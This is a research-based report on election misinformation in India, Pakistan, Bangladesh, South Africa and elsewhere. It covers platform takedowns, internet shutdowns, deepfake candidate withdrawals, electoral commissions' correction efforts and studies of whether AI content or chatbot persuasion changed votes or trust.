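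*Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) reports that Meta made 5.44 million restrictions in India in the first half of 2026, up from about 28,000 in the same months of 2025. Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million. India's total is about 18 times the number of links that authorities say they sent to all platforms combined, though the periods differ by a few months. Meta may be counting every copy of a flagged video, or blocking material that nobody had reported. Either way, an average of 1,250 restrictions an hour leaves little time for a person to consider each one.

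### Criticism of the commission

In October 2026 opposition parties and a protest movement called the Cockroach Janta Party demanded the resignation of India's chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. They alleged that the commission's revision of the voter rolls had illegally removed 130 million people. During the protests many users found that Instagram had hidden their posts in India. *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group SFLC.in, describes the restrictions as a crackdown on dissent.

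SFLC.in recorded 268 restricted posts and 83 restricted accounts in 29 days of October, compared with 51 posts in July. These are only the cases it learned of, and some concern topics other than the commission. *Shrinking reach, silent bans* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a journalist with 772,000 followers whose videos disappeared within about half an hour of being uploaded.

The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that officials targeted criticism of the commission, but it does not show who requested any particular removal. Platforms often told users only that a post was unavailable for legal reasons, and told some users nothing. In some of the cases below, the requester can be identified from the available evidence.

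| What platforms restricted | Who requested it | How that is known |
|---|---|---|
| Four political posts on X, April 2024 | Election commission | X published the orders |
| Posts about a commission letter with a BJP seal, March 2026 | Kerala Police, then reporting to the commission | Notices to users |
| Scroll's Instagram post about the same letter | Not established | Instagram cited only a "legal request" |
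| LiveLaw's reel about the commission's court filing, October 2026 | Not established | |
| A satirical post about a bill on redrawing constituencies, late 2026 | Information technology ministry | X's notice to the user |
| The Facebook page of the Srinagar MP Ruhullah Mehdi | A law enforcement agency | Meta told a court |

The Kerala case is the strongest evidence for the charge. In March 2026, before a state election, the commission sent parties a letter that bore the seal of the BJP's Kerala branch. The commission said that the party had submitted a photocopy of an old directive with the party's seal on it, and that an official had forwarded the copy by mistake. The commission withdrew the letter, and the state's chief electoral officer announced that the official who had handled the file had been suspended.

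On the day of that announcement, Kerala Police ordered platforms to remove posts about the letter, including posts by journalists and opposition politicians. The police argued that the posts insulted a national institution, threatened public order and used a withdrawn letter to spread false allegations, according to Scroll's *Kerala Police orders social media platforms to remove posts carrying EC letter* (2026). They also warned that platforms that refused could be liable for abetment.

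The letter was genuine, and the commission had admitted sending it. A post that accused the commission of working for the BJP may have been wrong, but it was about a real document. The police were reporting to the commission because the Model Code was in force, although Scroll's account doesn't show that the commission asked for the order. The commission could have published its explanation and left the posts up.

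Other cases look more like careless automation than an attempt to protect the commission. The reel that Instagram blocked in October explained the commission's version of events in a Supreme Court case, according to LiveLaw (2026), a legal news site. Somebody trying to protect the commission would have had little reason to hide its defence. Alt News reported that Instagram had restricted one of its fact-checks because it contained the word "Khalistani", which refers to a Sikh separatist movement. A filter that blocks a word wherever it appears would also block posts that correct false claims.

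LiveLaw asked the Delhi High Court to restore two reels and challenged the rules on automated blocking, and in November the court asked the other side to reply (LiveLaw, 2026). The case may reveal who requested the restrictions. In Mehdi's case, a court hearing partly revealed this, according to Bar and Bench's *Srinagar MP Ruhullah Mehdi's Facebook page blocked after notice*.

### How the government replied

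The election commission does not appear to have responded publicly to the complaints about October. A senior official said the information technology ministry was not issuing the takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). A month later, X told the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy that the ministry had asked it to restrict the satirical post in the table. Both statements may be true, because police forces and other agencies can send their own notices.

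The ministry wrote to platforms shortly before the main protest in Delhi on 10 October. It was worried that unlawful posts about the protests could disturb public order or incite violence, according to Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026). In the advisory, it asked platforms to add labels and context, and said their actions had to comply with the law, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reported. The following week, the ministry asked Meta to review how its system recommends posts about law and order.

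In August the government's fact-checking unit had defended the takedown system as a whole, saying that only authorised officials could send notices and that ministries and state governments periodically reviewed them. It also argued that Indians post so much on Meta's platforms that, on average, perhaps one item in every 78,703 would be unlawful, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). That is a fair argument for having a takedown system, but it is not evidence that officials picked the right posts.

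The unit also said that most of the unlawful content flagged by the home ministry's cybercrime centre over two years involved financial fraud, child sexual abuse material or offences against women and children. But states sent 82% of the links between March and July, so this description covers less than a fifth of the links from those months. A breakdown of the states' requests by subject would be a much better response to the critics.

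Courts have started to impose limits on removals. In August 2026 the Supreme Court told Meta to restore the Facebook and Instagram pages of the Aam Aadmi Party's Gujarat branch once the party had removed the objectionable posts, according to Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages*. The order treats individual posts as removable but protects the page as a whole. In October a high court held that authorities must notify affected users, although the rules do not require it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Notice matters because someone who does not know which agency complained cannot challenge its reasons.

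South Africa's system has more safeguards against this kind of dispute. Outside reviewers assess complaints, including those about the commission, and the platform makes the final decision. However, a harmful fake may stay online during the review, or permanently if it is on X. India's system is much faster and reaches every large platform, but it lets officials remove posts about themselves. A reasonable compromise would keep fast orders for narrow, checkable harms, such as a false voting date or a fake nude, and send claims about the commission's own conduct to a court or an independent panel.

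### Shutting down the internet

Governments can also stop people from seeing false content by cutting their internet connection. Pakistan's interior ministry suspended mobile phone services nationwide on 8 February 2024, the day of the general election. It cited security, after bombings the day before had killed more than 20 people in Balochistan. The chief election commissioner declined to ask for service to be restored, saying the commission would be blamed if an attack followed.

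Fixed-line internet still worked, but Pakistan has only a few million fixed connections and well over 100 million mobile internet subscriptions. Voters could no longer text the commission's 8300 number to find their polling station. The ministry later blamed poor connectivity for the late results, and the delays strengthened suspicions of rigging.

The shutdown also made it harder to correct false claims. A fake recording on the eve of the vote had Imran Khan calling for a boycott, and his party denied that it was real. Once the mobile networks were off, supporters who had heard the recording but missed the denial could not easily look it up, send the clip to a fact-checker or ask the party. The recording stayed on phones that had already downloaded it, and people could still repeat the claim outside polling stations. No fact-checking organisation appears to have measured how many people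 this affected.

Nine days after the vote, Pakistan also blocked X, and the block lasted until May 2025. The interior ministry later told a court that the company had not followed lawful government directions. People without a VPN lost access to journalists and fact-checkers on X as well as the posts the government objected to.

Uganda's communications regulator cited misinformation as a reason when it ordered internet providers to suspend public access two days before the election of 15 January 2026. Earlier that month, a government official had dismissed reports of a planned shutdown as false, and the suspension left the public unable to check later official statements online.

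## Correcting falsehoods near voting day

When a fake recording appears two weeks before an election, officials have time to examine it, ask a platform to remove it and tell voters the truth. They have to do all of this before the polls close if it appears the night before voting. Suppose someone in India posts a fake at 9 p.m. that night, a voter reports it at 7 a.m. and officials take two hours to check it. The platform then has three hours to act on their notice, so the fake can legally stay online until noon, when many people have already voted.

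Falsehoods multiply in the last hours before voting. Dismislab counted election falsehoods over 72 days around Bangladesh's 2026 vote, and 18% of them came from the 48 hours before polling day, a daily rate more than six times the average.

India, Pakistan and Bangladesh all ban campaigning just before the vote, so a candidate who answers a fake with "I am still standing, so vote for me" may be breaking the ban. Commissions could remove this doubt by announcing beforehand that factual denials are allowed.

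### False withdrawals in Bangladesh

Bangladesh voted on 7 January 2024. A Facebook video appeared to show Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in the Gaibandha-1 constituency, withdrawing and asking her supporters to back Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party. A second video appeared to show Beauty Begum, an independent in Bogura-2, withdrawing in much the same words. Aman's *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* reports that whoever made the videos animated still photographs and added computer-generated voices. The two Facebook pages that spread them had launched on the same day, which suggests a single operator.

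BOOM (2024) dates both videos to the eve of the election, while Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* (2026) reports that the Nigar video went viral on the morning of the vote. Both could be right if few people saw the Nigar video overnight, in which case most of its audience saw the claim with less than eight hours of voting left.

Nigar's campaign responded first. Her two Facebook pages, which had about 4,000 and 6,500 likes, posted graphics and videos calling the withdrawal a rumour, according to Raso's *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*. Raso's fact-check for Dismislab followed the same day. Raso noted that the lips in the video did not match the words, but the simplest evidence was a set of new photographs of Nigar visiting polling stations. The video and the page it came from had disappeared by the time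 The Daily Star published *Deepfake video targeting Gaibandha-1 candidate surfaces on Facebook* (2024) that day. The report does not identify who removed them.

Bangladesh's commission does not appear to have issued a correction, although it could have done so without examining either video. The deadline for withdrawing had passed on 17 December, so both names were on the ballot and votes for them would count. Saying so would have addressed only part of the claim, because a candidate can stop campaigning and endorse a rival at any time, and only the candidate can deny having done so. Nigar won, while Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes. Nobody can say how many votes she lost because of the video.

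Other false withdrawal announcements in that election were made without AI. One candidate said a hacker had used his Facebook account to announce his withdrawal, and he went to the police and held a press conference. False announcements about two others appeared on a fake account or in a graphic styled like a news channel's.

False claims that candidates had withdrawn spread again on the eve of the February 2026 election, in at least half a dozen constituencies. Rahman's *Night of rumours* identifies only one AI-generated video among them, about an independent in Narayanganj-2. Most were plain posts or fake news graphics, often from verified pages. Candidates again did most of the correcting, some of them live on Facebook. The true situation in Chattogram-8 was confusing, because Jamaat-e-Islami had backed an ally's candidate but its own candidate had failed to withdraw in time and was still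 on the ballot. The commission was the natural source for a clear explanation there.

### A false boycott call in Pakistan

Late on 7 February 2024, several X accounts posted audio in which a voice like Imran Khan's announced that his party, the PTI, would boycott the next day's election. The PTI called it fake on X soon afterwards, according to Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls?* (2024). The denial mentioned the turnout expected "tomorrow", so the party must have posted it before midnight. Khan's account also posted a video on 7 February, recorded before his arrest, urging people to vote.

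Soch Fact Check (2024), a Pakistani fact-checking site, then published its assessment while voting was under way. It relied on the party's denial and called the clip "likely AI-generated", but could not verify the audio. Two outside experts told Logically Facts with high confidence that the voice was synthetic. Almost 22 hours after the polls had closed, Gandhi (2024) reported in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls* that BOOM's detection tool put the probability that the voice was synthetic at only 59%.

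| | Bangladesh, Nigar video | Pakistan, Khan audio |
|---|---|---|
| Fake appeared | 6 January or the morning of 7 January | Late evening, 7 February |
| First denial | Candidate's pages, 7 January | Party's X account, before midnight |
| First fact-check | Dismislab, 7 January | Soch Fact Check, during voting on 8 February |
| Removal | Original video gone the same day | X posts still circulating on 9 February |
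| Commission's correction | None apparent | None apparent |
| Polls closed | 4 p.m., 7 January | 5 p.m., 8 February |

The PTI responded quickly, but voters had little time to see its denial. If the audio appeared at 9 p.m., it came 20 hours before the polls closed. The government shut down mobile networks for the nine hours of voting, and most people would have slept for about seven of the other 11. A voter who relied on a phone would therefore have been awake and online for about four hours.

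The party's own use of AI may have made the fake easier to believe. Supporters had spent weeks listening to authorised messages in a cloned Khan voice, so a slightly artificial sound was no reason to doubt a new one. The script also had Khan call the Election Commission of Pakistan "compromised". A listener who accepted that would have discounted any correction from the commission, so the party was the only credible source for its supporters. The commission could have helped most by confirming that voting would go ahead and pointing to the party's denial.

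The Khan audio was one of several versions of the same boycott claim. Soch Fact Check (2024) found that someone had added a boycott call near the end of a genuine video that the candidate Muhammad Basharat Raja posted on 1 February. Other versions put new audio over footage of a party lawyer and a senior vice-president. A version about the rival PML-N used no AI. According to The Express Tribune's *Fractious poll fertile ground for disinformation* (2024), someone reposted footage of the party's leader, Nawaz Sharif, pledging to sit out a vote in 2007.

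VOA's *Deepfakes, Internet Access Cuts Make Election Coverage Hard, Journalists Say* (2024) reported that nearly all the people shown in the fakes had to issue their own denials. Pakistan's commission did not answer VOA's questions, but on the same day as the Khan audio, its spokesman in Sindh province rejected a video that supposedly showed officials stamping ballots. The ballots carried a cricket bat, a symbol that no party had in that election, WE News (2024) reported.

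### The commissions' own channels

The Election Commission of India launched an online register of corrections during the 2024 general election campaign, according to Deccan Herald's *EC launches 'Myth vs Reality Register' to combat fake news* (2024). The site has sections for exposed fakes, common myths and frequent questions. The commission says on its *Myth vs Reality* page that it will update the register "periodically" after checking claims. The Office of the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, opened a separate register three weeks before the 2025 state vote and described it in *The Chief Electoral Officer (CEO) of Delhi, Ms R. Alice Vaz, Launches* (2025).

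A register suits old claims that return at every election, such as the claim that hackers can change votes on India's voting machines. Journalists and fact-checkers can cite it or link to it. It is much less useful against a new recording released just before a vote, because voters have to know the register exists and look for it. The election office in Puducherry, a small territory in southern India, tried to bring voters to its corrections. The CEO Puducherry guide for 2024 listed a telephone helpline, a WhatsApp number for reporting suspect messages and a Tamil hashtag alongside the link to the register.

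By July 2026, the Indian commission was also training the staff who would write its rebuttals. More than 260 media officers from 16 states and territories attended a one-day conference with sessions on press notes and misinformation, according to ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026).

South Africa's commission posts corrections on social media and holds press briefings, which continue during the vote count. In 2024 it rebutted claims that the pens in polling stations used disappearing ink and that it had changed votes on its results dashboard. False claims continue after the polls close because people start circulating unofficial results. SAnews' *Government reiterates warning against election misinformation* (2026) reports that two days after the November 2026 vote, a government spokesman at the commission's results centre asked people to wait for official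 figures and warned that police had arrested people over misinformation. The warning would have been better coming from the commission, since the government's own party was contesting the election and the government therefore had an interest in the results.

Nigeria's Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) still had much of its system to build in 2026. Its chairman, Joash Amupitan, set out a plan that included a rapid-response team to answer falsehoods within the same news cycle and public explanations of known weaknesses before anyone could exploit them. Arise News' *2027 Polls* reported that INEC was also considering a mock presidential election to test how it accredits voters and transmits results, though the commission was still waiting for its full funding. A public rehearsal could also teach voters what a normal delay looks like. When INEC's results portal failed in 2023,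 the commission had to explain the failure to voters who already suspected rigging.

Amupitan added that Nigeria could not simply copy foreign methods, because it has many languages and uneven internet access. Radio deals with both problems. It also keeps working when a government switches off mobile networks, as Pakistan's did on 8 February 2024, so the country's electoral commission could have asked stations to broadcast an hourly statement that day. South Africa's public broadcaster has stations in each official spoken language. A short recording in Hausa or Xitsonga can then be shared on WhatsApp in the same form as the rumour, unlike an English press release. Because an official's recorded voice is easy to clone, each message should give listeners a way to confirm it, such as a helpline number.

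### Claims about the commission itself

Most of the well-documented claims about commissions needed no AI. Several used genuine footage of officials doing their jobs.

| Claim | What was true | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2011 to 2024: unused votes go to the ruling ANC | Officials count only valid votes that people cast | Commission in 2019, media and fact-checkers in 2024 |
| Pakistan, February 2024: surplus ballots prove a plan to rig the vote | Each voter received two ballots, one national and one provincial | The news agency AFP |
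| Bangladesh, April 2026: a video shows fake voting at a by-election | An official was putting the required seal on ballot papers | BanglaFact, a unit of the state-run Press Institute |
| South Africa, November 2026: officials moved ballots in a car to rig the vote | They were carrying a sealed box for voting at home | Africa Check |

The South African ballot-box video appeared on TikTok late on 2 November 2026, two days before the main vote. It showed people in the commission's clothing in a car in Rustenburg. Africa Check published its correction the next day, according to allAfrica's *Video of South African Electoral Commission Officials Transporting Ballots Is Not Evidence* (2026). A detection tool would not have helped, because the footage was real and only the explanation was false. ITWeb reported that the commission's chief electoral officer, Sy Mamabolo, also urged people to check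 the context of such videos, but at a briefing after voting had ended.

Commissions can predict many of these misunderstandings. They know officials will drive ballot boxes between houses and stamp papers before handing them to voters. If they published a short video of each procedure the week before voting, showing what a proper seal looks like, voters could compare it with a suspicious clip. The videos would also help voters notice a real breach.

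The rumour about unused votes has lasted much longer. DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* found it in posts from as early as 2011. The commission denied it on Twitter in 2019, explaining that only valid votes count. In 2024 the news site Daily Maverick, Africa Check and the legal advocacy group Section27 all published corrections, but the rumour persisted until the election.

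One reason may be that it distorts something real. Suppose 60 people vote in a district and 24 choose the ANC, giving it 40%. If 10 opposition supporters who stayed at home had voted too, the ANC would have had 24 of 70 votes, or 34%. Nobody gives the absent supporters' votes to the ANC, but their absence does increase its share. A correction that explains this is more convincing than a flat denial because it acknowledges what people have noticed.

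### What experiments found

Corrections generally reduce false beliefs among people who see them. In a 2021 study, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Britain. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while exposure to a false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Most of the effects lasted more than two weeks.

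On those averages, a correction would cancel the effect of a falsehood if it reached about one in eight of the people who had seen the falsehood. But the experimenters showed participants the fact-check, and getting a correction to voters is the hardest part on election eve. A cloned voice of a party leader may also do more damage than the ordinary rumours in the study.

In private chats, a correction has to come from someone in the group. In a study of about 5,100 people in India, published in 2023, Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard found that corrections from other users substantially reduced belief in false claims, and that citing a source seldom made them much more effective. This supports a request in South Africa's 2026 campaign, reported by SAnews, that people who learned a post was false tell everyone they had sent it to. In Zimbabwe in 2020, Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy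 and Shelley Liu tested WhatsApp messages about COVID-19 from a civil society group that recipients already followed. Knowledge about the virus rose by 0.26 standard deviations, a modest but useful gain from a couple of short messages.

Prebunking means warning people about a likely falsehood, or giving them the correct facts, before they meet it. The evidence from India is mixed:

- Badrinathan gave people in Bihar an hour of in-person training during the 2019 election, in an experiment with 1,224 participants. On average they became no better at spotting false stories, and supporters of the governing BJP became worse at spotting those that favoured their party.
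- Andrew Guess and colleagues tested short written tips in 2019. The ability to tell true from false headlines improved by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample, but did not change in a mostly rural sample in northern India.
- Trisha Harjani and colleagues tried a game about misinformation on 757 people in northern India and found no benefit.
- Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues ran a course of classes for about 13,500 school students in Bihar. The students became clearly better at judging news, and the effect was still there four months later.

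These programmes taught general scepticism, which seems to take months of lessons. A commission would usually have a simpler message, for example that nobody can postpone voting by voice note. None of the four studies tested giving people a specific fact like this in advance. The closest evidence comes from the United States and Brazil, where John Carey and colleagues (2025) found that explaining election safeguards in advance reduced belief in claims of fraud.

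### When a correction does harm

A correction can tell people about a falsehood they would otherwise have missed. In Bangladesh, the fake page in Nigar's name had four likes when her team took a screenshot, while her own two pages together had more than 10,000. Some of her followers probably heard about the fake withdrawal only from her denial. The risk seems small. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found little evidence in 2020 that people who first heard a false claim in a correction came to believe it. A commission can still reduce it by opening with the true fact, such as "Nahid Nigar is on the ballot and polls close at 4 p.m.", not replaying the clip, and sending the correction only to the constituency concerned.

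Distrust of whoever issues the correction is a more serious problem. International IDEA's *Bangladesh General Election, 7 January 2024* attributes low confidence in the country's commission to opposition boycotts and a lack of transparency. Many Bangladeshis would therefore have had more reason to believe Nigar than the commission. Independent fact-checkers face suspicion too. When Africa Check posted a TikTok video on the rumour about unused votes, one user asked how anyone could know Africa Check was genuine. An AI-generated host called Zanele presented the video, which probably added to the doubt.

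Commissions can also lose trust by labelling a weak reply a fact-check. In August 2025 Alt News examined five responses from India's election commission and its state and local offices to complaints about voter rolls, and found all of them misleading. The chief electoral officer of Uttar Pradesh denied that two voters named by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi were on the state's rolls. Alt News downloaded the 2025 rolls and found both. Two other "fact-checks" mainly challenged Gandhi to sign a formal declaration, without addressing whether the allegations were true.

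When Scroll reported that the commission's Bihar office had replaced searchable voter lists with scanned copies, the office also responded, saying that the list of voters had not changed, which Scroll had never disputed. When a claim is about a commission's own work, the commission would do better to publish the records so that outsiders can check them. In Bihar, that would have meant putting the searchable files back online.

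## Whether AI-generated content changed votes or trust

Candidates and fact-checkers exposed many of the fakes in these elections within a day, but a fake can do damage before anyone exposes it. It could change whether or how people vote, weaken their trust in the result or hurt the person it depicts. These effects can occur separately. For example, the fabricated video of Rumeen Farhana in a bikini could humiliate her without changing a vote, since she was not standing for election.

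| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Changed votes | People who met a fake voted differently from similar people who did not | Experiments outside elections |
| Lower turnout | Turnout fell where a false boycott call or withdrawal circulated, but not in similar places | National turnout figures |
| Weaker trust in results | The same people trusted the result less after meeting fakes | Surveys that asked different people each time |
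| Harm to the person depicted | Accounts from victims, threats, departures from politics | Individual accounts, with few counts |

Measuring whether AI-generated content changed votes, turnout or trust requires a comparison group, because many other things change them during a campaign. Ghana's turnout fell from 78.89% in 2020 to 60.88% in 2024, according to *Safeguarding Democracy* (Heinmaa and Schaible, 2025), a study of seven countries for International IDEA. Four days before the 2024 vote, a fake recording circulated in which the governing party's candidate, Mahamudu Bawumia, appeared to call Ghanaians gullible. Bawumia received about 1.8 million fewer votes than the party's candidate had in 2020, while the opposition's total rose slightly. The recording could explain this pattern if it persuaded the party's supporters to stay at home, but so could anger over inflation, which had passed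 50% in late 2022. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know where the recording circulated, and nobody appears to have collected that information.

Even a real effect on votes could be too small to measure. About 16 million people voted in South Africa in 2024, so each of the 400 seats in the National Assembly represented roughly 40,000 votes. If a fake reached 800,000 voters and changed the minds of 1% of them, it would move 8,000 votes, which is a fifth of one seat and far less than any opinion poll could detect.

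Harm to the person depicted is much easier to establish than an effect on votes or trust, because the victim can describe it. Azma Bukhari, the information minister of Pakistan's Punjab province, told AFP in 2024 that a sexualised deepfake had left her shattered. Heinmaa and Schaible found that false stories frequently targeted women, especially in Mexico and Pakistan. Such attacks do not require AI. According to CIVICUS (2025), cheap fakes in Namibia used gender stereotypes to question President Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah's fitness for office. *Generative Propaganda* describes several Indian candidates who authorised AI portrayals of themselves, so not everyone depicted is a victim.

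### The study of South Africa's 2024 election

The most direct attempt to measure AI's effect on one of these elections came from Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections*, a policy paper for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. They could not observe changed votes, so they used three proxy indicators, which are measurable things that ought to move if AI had mattered:

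- the amount of AI-generated disinformation
- foreign manipulation and interference
- changes in public trust in the government and the media.

Researchers found few AI incidents, mostly isolated deepfake images and impersonations. The incidents were spread over the months before the vote, with a few after it. The researchers quote fact-checkers at Africa Check, who had also seen "far less AI-powered false information than anticipated", particularly in coordinated campaigns. Most misinformation came from older sources.

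The three researchers found influence operations but little direct evidence of a large foreign campaign. They suggest that Russia has less need for covert methods in South Africa because it has open ties with the ANC that date from the struggle against apartheid. Local influencers for hire were more active. Some promoted one party and attacked another, then did the reverse in a later campaign.

South Africans' trust in the news media rose from 49% in 2019 to 61% in 2022, then fell to 57% in 2024, still well above the global average of 40%. On trust in government, the researchers cite a survey by the polling network Afrobarometer in which 83% of South Africans said the country was heading in the wrong direction, up from 46% in 2011. They conclude that AI-generated disinformation does not appear to have had a significant impact, and they credit public awareness, internet freedom and an independent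 press.

The low number of incidents is reasonable evidence that the effect was small, since a fake that few people see cannot change many votes. The trust figures add very little. The 2024 figure for trust in the media comes from the Reuters Institute's annual survey, which interviewed people early in the year, months before the vote on 29 May, so it cannot show how the last months of the campaign affected trust. Trust in the media fell four points in the two years when generative AI spread, but the survey covers only about 2,000 people per country, and chance alone could account for much of a change that size. Even a precise measure of trust in the media would not show whether people believed the election result.

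Awareness is also a weak explanation for why one country would resist fakes better than others. In a 2023 Ipsos survey, 77% of South Africans agreed that AI makes it easier to generate realistic fake news, only three points above the 74% worldwide.

The number of incidents found depends on where people looked. Van Damme and colleagues mapped the election debate on X, where politicians and journalists gather. But they report that 96% of South Africans prefer WhatsApp for communication, and that fact-checkers and analysts cannot easily see what circulates there.

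The most serious attack on trust in the result that the researchers describe did not depend on AI. On 26 May, three days before the vote, members of Jacob Zuma's MK party stormed the electoral commission's storage facilities and posted pictures of blank ballot boxes, hinting that someone was stealing votes. Researchers publicly warned about the story as it began to spread. Commentators also thought that MK's unexpectedly strong result had made it less keen to pursue the claim, though the party still went to court over votes it said were missing.

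### International IDEA's two studies

Heinmaa and Schaible covered seven countries that voted in 2024 and found coordinated influence networks in all of them. AI's role was smaller and more varied.

| Country | AI-generated content | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 1.9% of misleading content in one analysis | A governing party network of 8,000 people, invented experts |
| Ghana | Fake audio of both main presidential candidates | Bots, old news presented as new |
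| Indonesia | Cartoons of Prabowo Subianto, the Suharto video, unreliable chatbots | Paid posters known as "buzzers" |
| Mexico | Fake intimate images, altered audio, investment scams | False stories from parties, bots |
| Mongolia | Not among the main methods | Slanted broadcasting, stories backed by China and Russia |
| Pakistan | Imran Khan's cloned speeches, false withdrawals | Volunteer networks, hashtag campaigns |
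| South Africa | Unsophisticated deepfakes | Paid influencers, attacks on the commission |

The study concludes overall that generative AI "has not yet had a serious impact on election campaigning". This is hard to reconcile with its account of Pakistan, in which social media and AI tools were key to making Khan's party the largest in the country. That is the study's strongest claim about votes, and it concerns speeches that Khan authorised. But it does not separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary social media, and many voters may have supported the party out of anger at Khan's imprisonment. Written messages might have won the same votes.

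The South African evidence conflicts too. Heinmaa and Schaible write that AI content circulated widely and caused confusion, citing a 2024 article by Van Damme. But Van Damme's separate study for the Naumann foundation found few examples. Both accounts could be true if a few items reached large audiences, but neither study measured audience size.

International IDEA's general review of 2024 gives a much larger figure. Asplund and colleagues report disinformation narratives in at least 43 of 54 national elections (79.6%). The Electoral Integrity Project, the academic group that co-produced the review, rounds this to "at least 80 percent" in its summary, *Electoral Integrity-IDEA report on 'Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections'*, and connects it with loosely regulated platforms and money that is hard to trace. The figure is easy to misuse because it covers disinformation made by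 any method, including spoken rumours and miscaptioned photographs, and counts an election with one false story the same as an election with thousands.

The confusion is especially likely because IPIE's count of AI incidents also produced a figure of four-fifths, which is the share of 50 countries with at least one reported political use of generative AI, including harmless uses. Neither figure measures effects on voters. In a separate passage on AI, Asplund and colleagues write that campaigns used it mainly for satire and that assessments found little impact on results, but that it is too early to understand the full implications.

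### The argument against panic

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. After the elections, Simon and Altay expanded the argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), starting from the point that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. A review of 40 field experiments on American general elections found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If professional campaigns with large budgets achieve so little, an anonymous fake is unlikely to do much better.

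AI-generated misinformation matters only if somebody makes it, voters see it and it persuades them. AI makes only the first of these much easier. Simon and Altay argue, as in 2023, that demand limits the spread of misinformation, and add that the people who consume most of it look for stories that suit their views. The Nigerian recording of politicians plotting to rig the vote fits this argument, because people believed its clumsy dialogue when they already expected rigging.

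They also doubt that personalised messages will change much, because a campaign needs current data on each voter and still has to pay to reach them. In experiments they cite, messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than general ones. *Generative Propaganda* reports that political marketers in India tailored AI videos to the caste and occupation of their audience, but nobody has shown that these videos won more votes.

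Simon and Altay discuss broadly democratic systems, so it is not clear how much of their argument applies to Bangladesh in January 2024, when the main opposition boycotted the vote, or to Pakistan, where the authorities had imprisoned the most popular opposition leader. They also accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available. Pakistani voters were in that position on polling day, when the government had shut down mobile networks. Simon and Altay argue that people rely on trusted news outlets that use AI with restraint, but their evidence about the outlets comes from Western democracies.

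### Hidden messages, lost trust and better tools

Private messaging is an obvious gap in the evidence. The study of Indian WhatsApp groups that Simon and Altay cite covered only messages marked as forwarded many times. If someone made a slightly different voice note for each of 500 wards and each reached 200 people, 100,000 people would hear one, but none would look viral. This gap matters more for ward elections, where a few dozen votes can decide the winner, than for national ones.

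People could also lose trust slowly, even if there are few fakes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines cases in Sudan in which people rejected truthful material because they thought it was a deepfake. It attributes this mainly to motivated reasoning, meaning that people accept evidence that suits their beliefs and dismiss the rest. Sudan has been in civil war since 2023, so its experience may not apply to elections elsewhere. Still, counting fakes could underestimate the problem, because the count would leave out genuine videos that people wrongly dismiss.

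An older experiment points in the same direction. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British participants versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake was more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Simon and Altay cite a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If people already lean towards disbelief, extra doubt may do more harm than extra fakes. Simon and Altay add that alarming talk about AI could reduce trust in democracy, a risk for any commission that warns voters about deepfakes.

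AI tools have also improved a great deal since 2024. Writing about the United States in *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warned that the mild outcome "should not be mistaken for stability". The AI share of election falsehoods in Bangladesh rose between 2024 and 2026, which supports their warning. An analysis on allAfrica noted in September 2026 that South Africa had not yet had a major election crisis linked to deepfakes. Simon and Altay expect some crude fakes to give way to polished AI ones, but consider it an open question whether these will persuade more people.

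### Experiments on persuasion

Recent experiments show that AI can change political opinions, mostly through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political opinions before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for a position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

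In a study published in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and by about 10 points in the other two countries. Not all of these shifts change votes, because a person can like a candidate somewhat more and still vote against them. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

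These results are much larger than the effects of political advertising that Simon and Altay describe. The effect of hidden AI persuasion seems closer to that of advertising. It barely changed people's opinions in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

Electoral commissions mostly deal with content that people hear or watch briefly and cannot argue with, such as a cloned voice or a video. The large effects came from studies in which participants agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, often for payment. Those studies are a better guide to what might happen if voters start asking chatbots whom to vote for. Labelling rules for party videos would not address that use.

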